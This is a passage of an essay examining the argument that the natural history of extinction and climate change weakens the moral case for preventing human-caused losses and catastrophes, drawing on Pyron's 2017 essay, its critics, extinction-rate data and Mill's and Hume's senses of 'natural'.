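# Does the natural history of extinction weaken the moral case for preventing human-caused catastrophes?

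## The argument from the history of life and its five premises

The natural-history argument draws a moral conclusion from the history of life. Almost every species that ever lived is extinct, and the climate has changed many times without human involvement. Proponents conclude that people have little moral reason to prevent the extinctions and climate change they cause. The argument appears in politics as well as in biology. When Patrick Moore (2019), a former Greenpeace activist, testified before the US House of Representatives, he cited a chart of the five major extinctions of the past 600 million years and claimed that conservation programmes had already reduced extinctions. The argument is usually made about animals and plants, but nothing in its premises restricts it to them, which raises the question of what it would imply about a catastrophe that killed people on a large scale or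 ended humanity.

### Pyron's essay and the replies to it

R. Alexander Pyron, an evolutionary biologist at George Washington University, made the argument in *We don't need to save endangered species. Extinction is part of evolution*, an essay published in the Washington Post on 22 November 2017. The Independent reprinted it two days later as *Species die. Get over it*. The essay begins with the Rio Pescado stubfoot toad of Ecuador. Biologists had found no population of the toad since 1995, but in 2013 Pyron and his colleagues came across several and sent them to a captive breeding centre. Pyron (2017) wrote that the toads will still go extinct one day, and that the world will be no poorer because new species will replace them.

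He then moved from the toad to the whole history of extinction. "Extinction is the engine of evolution," he wrote, meaning that it clears away poorly adapted species and lets others flourish. By his figures, 99.9 per cent of all species, as many as 50 billion, are already extinct, and single mass extinctions have removed up to 95 per cent. He treated climate the same way, noting that the Earth has been at least eight degrees Celsius warmer within the past 65 million years and that a kilometre of ice covered the site of Boston 21,000 years ago. He concluded that extinction "does not carry moral significance, even when we have caused it".

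Pyron did not extend this to people. He wrote that a billion climate refugees, widespread famine and the collapse of industries would matter, and that they give us a moral reason for conservation. Two degrees of warming would flood most coastal cities, even though it would leave most life on land untouched. He therefore recommended burning less fossil fuel, keeping waterways clean and saving whatever species are easy to save, for the sake of "the coming billions of people". He opposed conserving species for their own sake, but his practical advice is fairly conventional.

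The magazine Reason called the essay fascinating, but most other readers disliked it. Proyect, in *Is mass extinction unimportant?*, counted 3,279 comments on the Post's page, most of them negative. Alexandre Antonelli and Allison Perrigo of the University of Gothenburg wrote an open letter, and the Post printed a short version on 15 December. Nearly 2,900 people had signed it by the time of the Bazely Lab's *Countering a Science Communications Failure*, a blog post from York University in Canada, and the radio station WYPR later put the number above 3,400. The letter says that extinction is natural but its present scale is not, with species disappearing up to 1,000 times faster than before humans. It adds that obscure species may turn out to be useful, as the fungus behind penicillin did. WYPR's commentary pointed out that this second reason is weak because it accepts Pyron's own standard,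 that other species count for what they do for people. The first reason is also limited, because an objection to the rate alone would no longer apply if the rate fell back to its old level.

Safina (2018), in *In Defense of Biodiversity*, objected to both the biology and the ethics. He argued that survival amid competition drives evolution, and extinction does not. A couple of acres of forest in eastern North America, where ice sheets repeatedly destroyed what grew there, hold a dozen tree species or fewer, while a similar area of the Amazon can hold 300. The comparison is suggestive at best, since the two regions also differ in warmth and rainfall, and Safina himself accepts that mammals multiplied after the dinosaurs were gone. His ethical objection is stronger because it does not depend on any count of species. He argued that an asteroid strike has no moral significance, whatever it destroys,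 because an asteroid cannot consider consequences. Since people can, their decisions to protect land or remove its protection are open to moral judgment.

Jerry Coyne of the University of Chicago replied to Pyron in *Biologist argues that we don't need to save endangered species* (2017), on his blog Why Evolution Is True. He doubted that diversity would return while people go on occupying the land, because humans, unlike ice sheets, have so far not retreated. He added that counting species leaves out the suffering of individual animals. They suffer when hunters shoot them, when fire takes their habitat or when the climate becomes intolerable, whether or not their species survives. Pyron had also offered Japan, which is both densely populated and densely forested, as a model for much of the planet. In Eco-Business' *'Extinction denial' is the latest anti-science conspiracy theory, biologists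 warn*, biologists point out that Japan has kept its own forests while taking timber from rainforests abroad.

Pyron answered on 30 November with a statement of about 1,100 words, *Biodiversity conservation is urgent and important, now and in the future*. In the passages that Proyect reprinted, he admits that he sensationalized parts of his argument and did not show the essay to colleagues. He also disowns the headlines, including one to the effect that biodiversity is worth preserving only when it helps us. But Ian Medeiros, a biologist at Duke University, pointed out on an ecologists' mailing list that the essay itself describes conservation as "for ourselves and only ourselves". He also noted that the word "retract" appears nowhere in the statement. Steen (2018), in *Making the Case ― Again ― for Saving Imperiled Species*, did not accept limited space as an excuse, since Pyron had spent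 247 words on the ways biodiversity can be bad.

Judged by the text alone, the critics have the stronger case. Pyron may have overstated what he believed, though, and his later academic work uses the fossil record much more narrowly. In *Macroevolutionary perspectives on Anthropocene extinction*, Pyron and Pennell (2022) suggest that some lineages may already have been heading for extinction before global change began, and that this could strongly affect how people ought to value their loss. Biologists would have to establish this for each lineage. The 2017 essay is still more useful for examining the general argument because it contains all the steps in one place.

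### The five premises

Pyron did not number his premises. Set out in order, they are these:

1. Extinction and climate change are ordinary events in the history of life.
2. Humans are part of nature, so the extinctions and climate changes that they cause are of the same kind as earlier ones.
3. What is ordinary in nature is not wrong and needs no prevention.
4. Every species ends anyway.
5. Life recovers, and new forms follow.

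Premises 1 to 3 form a single argument that needs all three. Fossils and old climate records can support premise 1, but nearly everything in them happened before there were people. Premise 2 extends the result to events with a human cause. Premises 1 and 2 only describe what happens, which does not by itself bear on what anyone should do, so the argument needs premise 3 to reach a moral conclusion.

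The case for premise 2 is stronger than its critics tend to acknowledge. Pyron compared people to beavers, whose dams eliminate the river species that cannot live in the new lake. May (2012), in *Extinctions and the impact of Homo sapiens*, gave a larger precedent, the early ecosystems that transformed the conditions of life on Earth by putting oxygen into the atmosphere. May's answer to whether man-made extinctions are any different was "Yes and no": the explosive growth of one animal species can count as one more evolutionary process with ecological consequences, but this species knows what is happening and could reverse it. An advocate of the natural-history argument can accept both halves of May's answer and deny that this awareness makes a moral difference, but would need a separate argument for that denial.

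People also tend to stretch Premise 2 into the stronger claim that humans cannot help being destructive. Cardini (2025), in *Destructive by nature?*, traces this claim to the debate over whether Ice Age hunters wiped out mammoths and other large animals. The belief that they did has often encouraged people to see environmental damage as part of human nature, and responsibility for the present crisis as shared by everyone, rich or poor. Premise 2 does not require any of this, because an action can be natural, in the sense of having evolved causes, and still be avoidable.

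The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Andrew Barton, a biologist at the University of Maine at Farmington, recognized this within days. In a letter to the Post, preserved in a message from the botanist Thomas Givnish, he called Pyron's facts "accurate enough" and the essay a value statement masquerading as science. On his view, a rebuttal that disputes only the facts misses the point. That criticism partly applies to the open letter, since its first objection is about extinction rates.

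Unlike premises 1 to 3, premises 4 and 5 can each support the conclusion without the other four, so refuting the first three would not undermine either one. Someone who thinks humans are utterly unlike any earlier cause of extinction can still hold that every species eventually dies out and that prevention only delays this. Pyron reasoned the same way about the climate, arguing that "the inexorable forces of space and geology" will eventually overrun any effort to keep it stable. Premise 4 supports the conclusion only on the unstated assumption that postponing a certain loss is worth little.

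An argument from premise 5 makes a different assumption, that later species make up for the ones that have gone extinct. Pyron argued this way when he set "a dozen or a hundred new species" against the loss of his toad. This assumption is in some tension with the claim that extinction has no moral significance, because if nothing of value is lost when a species goes extinct, later species have nothing to make up for. An advocate can present the two as alternatives, holding that extinction is no loss and that, if it is one, evolution repairs it. But then premise 5 has to be defended on the supposition that the loss was real.

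### What counts as extinction, and what counts as catastrophe

Part of the dispute arises because "extinction" refers to several different things. On the basic definition, a species is extinct when its last member has died, a wording that *The epistemological implications of species extinction* takes from Purvis and colleagues.

Background extinction is the steady loss of species between mass extinctions, as when a species dies out because a new competitor has moved into its range. A mass extinction is the worldwide loss of a large share of species, often defined as three quarters or more, in a geologically short interval. The largest came at the end of the Permian period some 252 million years ago, when huge volcanic eruptions drove global warming and a loss of oxygen. *Circling the drain*, a paper on the present extinction crisis, sets the threshold at 76 per cent. By that measure, it counts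 five mass extinctions in 550 million years, roughly one every 110 million, and classes them as rare.

Many extinction events fall between background extinction and mass extinction. In *Biodiversity crisis or sixth mass extinction*, Rull (2021) describes episodic extinctions, which are abrupt bursts well above the background level, and stresses that not all of them qualify as mass extinctions. Safina gives the regional losses of the ice ages as an example of many species disappearing without a mass extinction.

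These distinctions matter for premise 1 because "ordinary" fairly describes background extinction but poorly describes an event that happens once in a hundred million years. Pyron's essay discusses both, from the loss of a single toad species to a sixth mass extinction, without marking the difference. He did write that mass extinctions occur "periodically", every 50 to 100 million years. Safina replied that they have no regular timing or common cause, and he is right about the timing, since an average interval does not imply regularity.

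Terminal extinction also differs from pseudoextinction. In terminal extinction, a lineage ends without descendants. Hunters and settlers reduced the passenger pigeon from billions to none within a century, and it left no descendants. In pseudoextinction, a species disappears because it has changed into a descendant species. The early human *Homo erectus* may be a case. If it was our direct ancestor, Safina writes, it is no more extinct than our own childhood. Steen thinks Pyron conflated the two, treating the slow change of lineages over millions of years as equivalent to ending them within a few years.

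How much this weakens Pyron's figure of 99.9 per cent depends on how many of the vanished species left descendants. In Coyne's summary of the argument on Why Evolution Is True, 99 per cent or more died out without any, and if that is right, the figure needs only a small correction. The distinction matters more for premise 4, because "every species ends" covers both species whose lineage continues under another name and species like the passenger pigeon, whose lineage ended.

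Catastrophic harm differs from species loss because it means harm to people on a global scale, from mass death up to human extinction. A worldwide nuclear war, for example, could kill hundreds of millions of people without ending a single species, and a beetle species could disappear from a forest without harming anyone. So a conclusion about species loss does not automatically apply to catastrophic harm.

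Human extinction belongs to both categories. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) sort its possible causes into exogenous threats, such as an asteroid impact, and anthropogenic ones, such as war. They note that all of these would require events that are historically very improbable or unprecedented. Whether premise 1 holds here depends on the comparison, because extinction is ordinary for species in general, but nothing in recorded human history resembles the end of humanity.

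### Three conclusions, and the exemption for humans

Writers draw conclusions of different strength from these premises. The mildest is that species loss matters less than conservationists say. A much stronger one is that human-caused catastrophe is not wrong, and the strongest is that there is no need to prevent human extinction. These conclusions do not follow from one another. For example, someone might think that the end of the human species would be no loss in itself and still regard killing people as wrong.

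Pyron argued for an extreme version of the mildest conclusion and rejected the other two. Proyect, writing to ridicule him, showed how easily the same reasoning extends to the conclusions Pyron rejected. If new species make extinction acceptable, he suggested, then missiles might level New York, Moscow and Beijing and we could look forward to better cities rising from the ashes. The parody works because premise 5 is a general claim about destruction and renewal, and anyone who relies on it needs to give a reason why it doesn't apply to people.

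Pyron's wording does not exclude humans either. He wrote that every species alive today will one day go extinct, which includes *Homo sapiens*. He also wrote that the world is no better or worse for the absence of sabre-toothed tigers, dodos "and our Neanderthal cousins". His exemption for humans therefore does not extend to Neanderthals, who made tools and buried some of their dead. A commenter on Coyne's post asked why humans should be a special case, and suggested that by his own reasoning Pyron ought to welcome replacement by AI, as our evolutionary descendant.

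One defence is partiality. People may favour their own kind, much as parents favour their own children, and a policy that puts human needs ahead of a frog's is not inconsistent. But parents who put their own child first do not usually think that the death of someone else's child lacks moral significance. Partiality can justify giving humans priority, but it does not by itself show that nothing else has value.

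A better defence is that Pyron never meant to exempt a species. His examples all concern individuals: refugees, hungry families, people in flooded cities, and future people who, he says, deserve a safe and happy life. He could hold that individual people always matter but that no species, including *Homo sapiens*, matters as such. This position is coherent, but it doesn't answer Coyne's objection about suffering, because animals are individuals too and Pyron gives no reason for excluding their pain.

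This position, however, undermines premise 3. Famine, flood and displacement are as ordinary in human history as extinction is in the history of life, yet Pyron wants people to prevent them. He therefore cannot accept the general rule that what is ordinary needs no prevention, and without that rule the ordinariness of extinction does not show that the loss of the toad is acceptable. His reason for dismissing the toad must instead be the one Barton identified, a prior judgment that only people count. An advocate who keeps the rule will have to apply it to famine and to the end of humanity as well.

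A more modest version of the argument avoids this difficulty and is probably the strongest. It drops premise 3 and uses the fossil record as a source of counterexamples. Michael Soulé, whose paper *What is Conservation Biology?* helped to found the field, held that the diversity of life has intrinsic value. If so, the advocate can say, the extinction of the sabre-toothed cats made the world worse, and so did the extinctions of billions of species nobody has heard of. Few people believe this or regret those extinctions. Perhaps, then, the loss of a species is not bad in itself, and conservationists should base their case on other grounds.

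This version needs no exemption for humans because it makes no claim about the value of individual lives. For the same reason, it supports only the mildest of the three conclusions, and it may not fully support even that one. In the sentence that Pyron quotes, Soulé called the "untimely extinction of populations and species" bad. Because of the word "untimely", his principle is already compatible with the view that the extinction of the sabre-toothed cats was not bad.

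## How common extinction and climate change have been, and how fast

Premise 1, that extinction and climate change are ordinary events in the history of life, is the most factual of the five, and hardly any biologist rejects it outright. Hatfield, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *The greatest extinction event in 66 million years?*, describe extinction as a fundamental evolutionary process that has removed more than 99 per cent of all species. But "ordinary" can mean that such events happen sooner or later, or that they happen at the present pace. Showing that present losses are nothing special requires both claims, and the evidence for the two is very different.

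### What the 99 per cent figure measures

Nobody has counted the species that have ever lived, so the percentage that are extinct is an estimate based on how long fossil species last. If the number of living species stays roughly constant and an average species lasts *d* years, the whole set of species turns over about *T*/*d* times in *T* years, and the share still alive at the end is roughly *d*/*T*. May estimated the life expectancy of a species at 1 to 10 million years. Animals have left abundant fossils for about 550 million years, so the living share comes to between 0.2 and 2 per cent, and the extinct share to between 98 and 99.8 per cent. Small changes in the assumptions are enough to explain why some writers give 99 per cent, Pyron gives 99.9 and an article by the David Suzuki Foundation gives 99.99. If there were fewer species in the distant past than now, the true extinct share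 is somewhat lower.

This calculation covers hundreds of millions of years and gives almost no information about any particular century. A species with a mean duration of a million years has about a 0.01 per cent risk of extinction per century and a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving the next thousand years. Its chance of lasting 10 million years is only about 1 in 22,000, so practically all such species disappear over geological time. One would therefore expect the 99 per cent figure even if extinctions were so rare that few naturalists ever witnessed one. The figure is no reason to think that a sudden rise in extinctions would be normal.

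The same arithmetic shows that mass extinctions caused only a small share of all extinctions. If a species lasts 1 to 10 million years, the world's species have been replaced between 55 and 550 times since animals became common. The five mass extinctions each removed between three quarters and 95 per cent of species, which adds up to about four complete replacements. That is at most 7 per cent of all extinctions, and perhaps less than 1 per cent. Nearly all of Pyron's 50 billion lost species therefore disappeared in background extinction or in smaller bursts, so the 99 per cent figure does not support treating a mass extinction as normal.

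### Measuring the rate

Biologists compare extinction rates in extinctions per million species-years, or E/MSY, a measure that Stuart Pimm and colleagues introduced in 1995. A species-year is one species existing for one year. Following 10,000 species for a century gives a million species-years, so at 2 E/MSY about 2 of those species would go extinct in that time. When the rate is steady, it equals a million divided by the average number of years a species lasts, so an average of a million years gives 1 E/MSY and an average of ten million gives 0.1. In an example from Rull, a burst of extinction that shortens the average mammal species' duration to 100,000 years raises the rate to 10 E/MSY.

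Unlike a bare count of extinctions, the rate per million species-years (E/MSY) takes account of how many species there were to lose. Cowie, Bouchet and Fontaine (2022) make this point in *The Sixth Mass Extinction* against John Briggs, a biologist who doubted that there is an extinction crisis and took half an extinction a year as the natural rate. With about 2 million described species, that is only 0.25 E/MSY. Because this baseline is lower than those his opponents use, it makes present losses look more abnormal than theirs do.

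Estimates of the background extinction rate vary by group. *A review of recent and future marine extinctions* gives 0.1 to 1 extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY) for fossil marine invertebrates and up to 1.8 for some groups of large animals. For mammals, Gerardo Ceballos and colleagues (2015) estimated about 2. Cowie and colleagues consider this estimate high, which makes it a cautious baseline for comparison with the present rate.

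Vertebrates have the best modern records. *Circling the drain* counts 338 vertebrate species recorded as extinct since 1500. The main vertebrate groups contain about 69,000 known species, according to the totals in Wiens and Saban (2025), *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*. The 338 losses over five centuries amount to roughly 10 E/MSY, five times the high background figure. The true rate is probably higher, because assessors have not examined every species and an extinction can go unrecorded for decades.

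*Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* (Ceballos, Ehrlich and Raven, 2020) uses a count of about 543 vertebrates lost since 1900. For the 29,400 species in the study, a background rate of 2 E/MSY would predict about 7 losses between 1900 and 2020, so the observed number is more than 70 times higher. The count of 543 can exceed a count that begins in 1500 only if it applies a looser standard of extinction. *Circling the drain* raises its total from 338 to 667 by including species that survive only in captivity and some that are under threat. The 2020 paper's other multiple, 117, comes from a thought experiment in which every species now on the brink dies out by 2050.

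All such multiples have the weakness of comparing a few centuries of observation with fossil rates averaged over very long periods. Extinctions seem to come in pulses, and a record that can't distinguish intervals shorter than a million years averages each pulse with the quiet time around it. Hatfield and colleagues report that palaeontologists may have underestimated the rate of the Late Triassic extinction a hundredfold, if it took 50,000 years instead of seven million. Fossils also miss species with small ranges. Nearly 30 per cent of today's tetrapods (four-limbed vertebrates) live where their remains have little chance of fossilising. A future palaeontologist would miss between 66 and 98 per cent of the present losses. Today's palaeontologists must be missing earlier losses of the same kind, so the true background rate was probably higher than fossils suggest.

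Sceptics are right to raise this point. It makes it hard to defend claims that extinction rates are 100 or 1,000 times normal, but it is less likely to remove the difference altogether. A normal rate of 10 extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY) would mean that vertebrate species last only 100,000 years on average. The David Suzuki Foundation's article gives one to two million years for mammals.

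### Whether a sixth mass extinction is under way

Cowie and his colleagues think that a sixth mass extinction has probably begun. They mainly object that the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) has assessed almost all birds and mammals but very few invertebrates for its Red List of threatened and extinct species. Research has had a similar bias. In a review that May cited, 69 per cent of 2,700 papers from two leading conservation journals dealt with vertebrates and 11 per cent with invertebrates.

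To get around this, Cowie and colleagues turned to land snails, whose shells outlast the animals. On Rurutu, an island in French Polynesia, searchers found only empty shells of the 19 native species in one snail family. Specialists had also assessed a random sample of 200 land snail species from around the world and judged that 10 to 17 per cent may be extinct. Cowie and colleagues assumed that this sample represents all known non-marine species, that these make up three quarters of known species, and that marine extinctions are negligible. On these assumptions, 7.5 to 13 per cent of the 2 million known species, or 150,000 to 260,000 species, have died out since about 1500, a rate of 150 to 260 E/MSY.

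They call the assumption about the sample bold, and the estimate depends heavily on it. Ten to 17 per cent of 200 snail species is 20 to 34 species. Most recorded mollusc extinctions are of land snails on oceanic islands, which are unusually vulnerable. The Red List classes 4.6 per cent of adequately assessed molluscs as extinct, against 1.5 per cent of birds and mammals. Butterflies and dragonflies, which fly and often have large ranges, appear to have lost fewer species than other insects. An estimate for all life based on snails is therefore likely to be too high.

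The objection to dividing extinctions by all known species is sound, because that method counts every unexamined species as a survivor. Wiens and Saban found 989 extinct species on the Red List. Dividing that number by all 2 million known species over 500 years gives about 1 extinction per million species-years (E/MSY), no more than the background rate. Dividing it by only the 163,022 species that IUCN has assessed gives about 12 E/MSY. This second rate may be too high, because assessors may be more likely to assess species they already suspect are extinct. Of some 4,000 species of diving beetle, they had assessed 24 and listed 6 as extinct, and collectors have since found one of the six alive in New Caledonia.

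| Count | E/MSY |
|---|---|
| Background, fossil marine invertebrates | 0.1–1 |
| Background, mammals | about 2 |
| Red List extinctions since 1500, divided by all known species | about 1 |
| Red List extinctions since 1500, divided by assessed species | about 12 |
| Molluscs that Cowie and colleagues judge extinct, divided by all known molluscs | 16 |
| Molluscs on the Red List, divided by adequately assessed molluscs | 91 |
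| All species, extrapolated from 200 land snails | 150–260 |

John Wiens, an ecologist at the University of Arizona, and Kristen Saban of Harvard count differently. Their paper responds to a claim by Ceballos and Paul Ehrlich that genera, groups of closely related species, are disappearing at a rapidly accelerating rate and that this endangers civilisation. Wiens and Saban counted a genus as extinct only if all its described species were gone. They found 102 such genera since 1500, or 0.45 per cent of those with at least one assessed species. More than half were birds or mammals, 76 per cent lived only on islands, and about 80 per cent had contained a single species.

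Wiens and Saban also found that Ceballos and Ehrlich had plotted the cumulative number of lost genera. A cumulative total can never fall, so it is a poor guide to whether losses are speeding up. Losses per decade were highest in the 1870s, 1890s and 1900s and have declined since, although the twentieth century still had the most losses of any century. Wiens and Saban fitted their downward trend from the peak onwards, which favours a falling line. Recent decades may also look better than they were because experts wait years before declaring a species extinct, but that delay is unlikely to explain a decline lasting a century. Conservation probably explains some of the decline. Another reason may be that the most vulnerable island genera had already died out.

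*Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows* (Stolte, 2025) describes a companion study of species with a similar result. Saban and Wiens examined 912 extinctions and found that losses of plants, arthropods and land vertebrates peaked about 100 years ago. Rats, pigs, goats and other introduced species caused many of the island extinctions, whereas most species now under threat live on continents and face habitat destruction. Past losses are therefore a poor basis for predicting whether future losses will rise or fall. Saban said she did not want people to read the study as a "carte blanche".

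Whether any of this counts as a mass extinction depends partly on the definition, and *A Sixth Mass Extinction?* argues that biologists have never settled on one. Taken literally, the usual threshold, the loss of 75 per cent of species in less than two million years, could be met without any fall in diversity. At a steady 2 E/MSY, a group would lose about 98 per cent of its original species in two million years, even if new species kept the total constant. The palaeontologist Jack Sepkoski avoided this problem by also requiring a fall in diversity.

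Current losses do not yet meet the 75 per cent criterion for a mass extinction. Cowie and colleagues accept this but argue that one has started. Barnosky and colleagues (2011) calculated that if every threatened species died out within a century and losses continued at that pace, land-dwelling amphibians, mammals and birds would each lose 75 per cent of their species in about 240 to 540 years. If only critically endangered species died out, over 500 years, and losses continued at that slower pace, it would take between 4,450 and 11,330 years. Both calculations assume that species now considered safe will later disappear as fast as threatened ones do today, which would probably require new causes of extinction. Hatfield and colleagues found no projection from known threats that reaches 75 per cent.

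Wiens made the same criticism in Popular Science's *Are we in a sixth mass extinction?*, saying that no one had demonstrated such an event quantitatively. Ceballos and Ehrlich replied, in a CNN report carried by the television station KVIA, that the past century's losses would have taken thousands of years in regular times. Both statements can be true, because Ceballos and Ehrlich were comparing rates and Wiens was comparing the share of species lost. The Spectator Australia (2025) quotes Cowie's complaint that playing down a mass extinction "gives support to those who would happily allow it to happen". That may be so, but how people will use a finding has no bearing on whether it is correct. Wiens and Saban published the last reply in that exchange, *Proponents of the Sixth Mass Extinction admit it is unsupported*.

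Hatfield and colleagues take a position between the two camps that seems the best supported. They count extinctions since the last interglacial period, about 130,000 years ago, and find that 11 per cent of mammal genera and about 12 per cent of bird species have disappeared. They conclude that these losses are far smaller than those in the event that killed the dinosaurs, but probably larger than those in most other extinction events in the 66 million years since. The possible exception is the transition from the Eocene to the Oligocene, 34 million years ago, when losses were spread over a million years or more.

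None of these positions implies that the present rate is ordinary. An advocate of the natural-history argument can fairly say that people have so far destroyed much less than the volcanoes did in the end-Permian extinction, but that extinction was one of the rarest events in the record. On the moral question, Wiens and Saban write that driving species to extinction is wrong and that people should prevent every extinction they would cause, whether or not it forms part of a mass extinction.

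### How fast the climate has changed

Premise 1 is also correct about the range of past climates. In *A 485-million-year history of Earth's surface temperature*, Emily Judd and colleagues (2024) combined geological evidence with climate models and found that the global average had varied between about 11 and 36 degrees Celsius. Today's average is about 15 degrees, near the cool end, so Pyron was right that the Earth has been at least eight degrees warmer. But each step in the reconstruction typically covers several million years, so a warming that took a century or even a few thousand years would not stand out. To compare speeds, researchers have to examine single events in finer detail.

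The closest comparison is the Palaeocene-Eocene Thermal Maximum, about 56 million years ago, when a large release of carbon warmed the planet by more than 5 degrees. Zeebe, Ridgwell and Zachos (2016), in *Anthropogenic carbon release rate unprecedented during the past 66 million years*, estimated how quickly that carbon entered the air. They reasoned that warming would lag behind a sudden release and that sediments would preserve the delay. They found no such lag, which suggested a slower release. *Current carbon emissions unprecedented in 66 million years*, in Eos, gives their result as 1.1 billion tonnes of carbon a year for about 4,000 years. People released about 10 billion tonnes in 2014, roughly nine times as much.

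At the 2014 rate, people would emit as much carbon as the entire PETM release, 4,400 petagrams, in 440 years. In a more recent review, Hatfield and colleagues give only an upper limit for the length of that release, less than 10,000 years. If the carbon entered over the full 10,000 years, the average rate was 0.44 petagrams a year, and the present rate is more than twenty times faster. A short burst could have been faster than the average, as with pulses of extinction. But for the PETM to match today's pace, nearly all of its carbon would have had to enter within a few centuries.

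The PETM does offer the advocate some support, because it shows that a warming of 5 degrees need not cause a mass extinction. In the deep sea, between 33 and 65 per cent of the species of bottom-dwelling foraminifera, a group of single-celled organisms with shells, died out. On land, however, Hatfield and colleagues found only limited evidence of extinctions among plants and mammals. It would be risky to expect the same outcome from a faster warming, especially now that farms and cities occupy much of the land that species would have to cross.

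Other rapid changes did far more damage. Hatfield and colleagues link the Late Ordovician extinction, about 445 million years ago, to cooling, glaciation and changes in ocean chemistry. Volcanic warming accompanied the end-Permian extinction. At the end of the Cretaceous, an asteroid threw up dust, soot and sulphate that blocked sunlight and abruptly cooled the planet. Warming was a key cause of most of the major extinctions, usually together with more acidic and oxygen-poor seas, so past climate change does not offer the reassurance that some advocates take from it.

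The cause of each warming has to be established separately, so past natural climate change does not show that the present change is natural. The carbon driving the present warming comes mainly from fuels that people burn. Judd and colleagues also found that carbon dioxide was the dominant influence on temperature throughout their record. If they are right, the large temperature swings in the past are evidence that the climate responds strongly to the gas that people are now adding.

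Past warmth is also weak evidence about harm to people, because no people lived through it. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, and farming and cities are far younger. Pyron acknowledged this when he warned about flooded coastal cities.

### Climate change as something to adapt to

Some evolutionary biologists instead conclude from the record that people cannot stop or even slow climate change, and should plan to adapt as other species do. *A Darwinian Guide to Surviving the Anthropocene*, which develops ideas from books by Salvatore Agosta and Daniel Brooks, makes this argument, calling climate change "an evolutionary feature of the biosphere" and a by-product of biological activity.

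The biological case rests on what Agosta and Brooks call ecological fitting. Organisms inherit more abilities than they currently use, and the unused ones let them survive when conditions change. The spongy moth, which people introduced to North America in 1869, can feed on more than 300 kinds of tree and has spread over 900,000 square kilometres. It has killed many trees, yet the eastern forests still function. The *Guide* infers that a shrinking population is often a sign of adjustment, and that conservationists who try to prevent nature from changing may obstruct the process that has allowed life to persist.

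This view is partly right. Some further warming is already unavoidable, and a reserve designed for the climate of 1950 may no longer suit the species inside it. There is also good evidence that life as a whole is hard to destroy. But evolution "has never failed" only by a very low standard, under which even the end-Permian extinction counts as a success. We also could not have observed a failure, because nobody would be here to record it.

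The claim that people cannot slow climate change is much weaker. Volcanoes and an asteroid caused some of the largest past changes, so climate change is not always a by-product of life. Where people are the cause, they can slow it by releasing less carbon. Even if some warming is certain, the amount affects how many species are lost. Hatfield and colleagues cite an analysis that predicted the extinction of 8.5 per cent of species at 3 degrees of warming and 16 per cent at 4.3 degrees. Larger and faster changes are also harder to adapt to, so the need to adapt is a reason to limit warming as well as to prepare for it. The Bramble Cay melomys, a rodent that lived on one small Australian island, had nowhere to go when storms and erosion destroyed its habitat. Hatfield and colleagues describe it as the first mammal whose extinction researchers attribute almost entirely to human-caused climate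 change.

Agosta and Brooks do not regard a catastrophe for people as acceptable. The *Guide* warns that urban, technological humanity faces "imminent collapse" if it fails to change, and recommends moving people out of vulnerable cities and giving up unlimited growth. Agosta and Brooks are confident only about the biosphere, which they describe as indifferent to the fate of any one species, including ours.

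## Whether what is natural is thereby acceptable

Even if palaeontologists found that earlier species had disappeared as fast as species do today, an advocate of the natural-history argument would still have to show that human-caused losses are natural in the way earlier ones were (premise 2) and that natural losses are acceptable (premise 3). These premises support the conclusion only if "natural" means the same thing in both, and it is hard to find a meaning that makes both true, although each looks reasonable on its own.

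### Mill's two senses of "nature"

In *On Nature*, John Stuart Mill distinguished two main meanings of the word "nature". The essay was published in 1874, after his death, in *Three Essays on Religion*, but according to that volume's introductory notice he wrote it between 1850 and 1858, before Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. Mill was arguing against a much older maxim, that people should follow nature, which Stoic philosophers had made a principle of morals.

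In the broad sense, nature is everything that happens, including human action, and the powers that cause it. A ship floats by the same laws as a tree the wind has blown into the water, and Mill counted even the intelligence that designs the ship among the powers of nature. In the narrow sense, nature is only what happens without human agency, so the floating tree is natural and the ship is not.

Mill then argued that the maxim "follow nature" gives no guidance in the broad sense of "nature", because nobody can act against the laws of nature. Someone who eats food and someone who swallows poison conform to them equally. In the narrow sense, he thought the maxim absurd, because the whole purpose of acting is to change what would otherwise happen. People would break it whenever they ploughed a field, built a house or put on clothes.

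The natural-history argument faces the same dilemma. Premise 2 is true in the broad sense of "natural", and Pyron's comparison of people with beavers relies on that sense. But biologists who breed rare toads in captivity and governments that protect wetlands are also part of nature. If being natural makes an extinction acceptable, it makes preventing the extinction acceptable too, so an advocate of the argument has no grounds for preferring one to the other. Murder would be acceptable for the same reason. In the narrow sense, premise 2 is false by definition, because human-caused extinctions do not happen without people.

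Mill's definition of nature in the narrow sense does not excuse unintended extinctions. He defined it as what happens without human agency, "or without the voluntary and intentional agency, of man". Sailors who brought rats to an island did not intend to exterminate its birds, so an advocate could use this wording to call that extinction natural. Many past extinctions would then count as natural, but so would the deaths of a hundred workers who could not escape a factory fire because the owner had locked the exits to prevent theft. He did not intend their deaths either, and nobody would excuse them as natural.

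Premise 3 is about what is *ordinary* in nature, which suggests a third meaning of "natural". David Hume considered this meaning in his *Treatise of Human Nature*, where he noted that people contrast the natural with the miraculous, the artificial, and the rare and unusual. He thought the last contrast has no exact boundary, because what seems rare depends on how many examples a person has seen. It is also a poor guide to morals, since heroic virtue is as unusual as extreme brutality.

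If "natural" means usual, premise 2 becomes the factual claim that human-caused extinctions resemble the usual ones. They may have similar mechanisms, as when a new predator arrives on an island, but they probably differ in pace.

| Meaning of "natural" | Premise 2: human-caused extinction is natural | Premise 3: what is natural is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Everything that happens | True | Makes murder acceptable, and conservation too |
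| What happens without human agency | False by definition | Leaves no reason to treat disease |
| What is usual | Doubtful, because of the present pace | Leaves no reason to reduce high child mortality |

The argument seems persuasive because a reader can accept premise 2 in the broad sense of "natural" and then read premise 3 in another. May's "Yes and no" avoids this mistake, because man-made extinctions differ from earlier ones in the narrow sense but not in the broad one.

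### Three objections that people often confuse

Critics of premise 3 tend to treat three separate objections as the same: that it derives an "ought" from an "is", that it commits the naturalistic fallacy, and that it is an appeal to nature. Only one of these applies directly to the premise.

Hume complained that writers on morality move from statements about what *is* the case to statements about what *ought* to be without explaining the step. He had earlier given the example of a sapling that outgrows and destroys the oak that seeded it. The sapling stands in the same relation to the oak as a murderous child does to its parent, yet nobody thinks the sapling is wicked. A description of who caused what is therefore not enough to show that an act is wrong.

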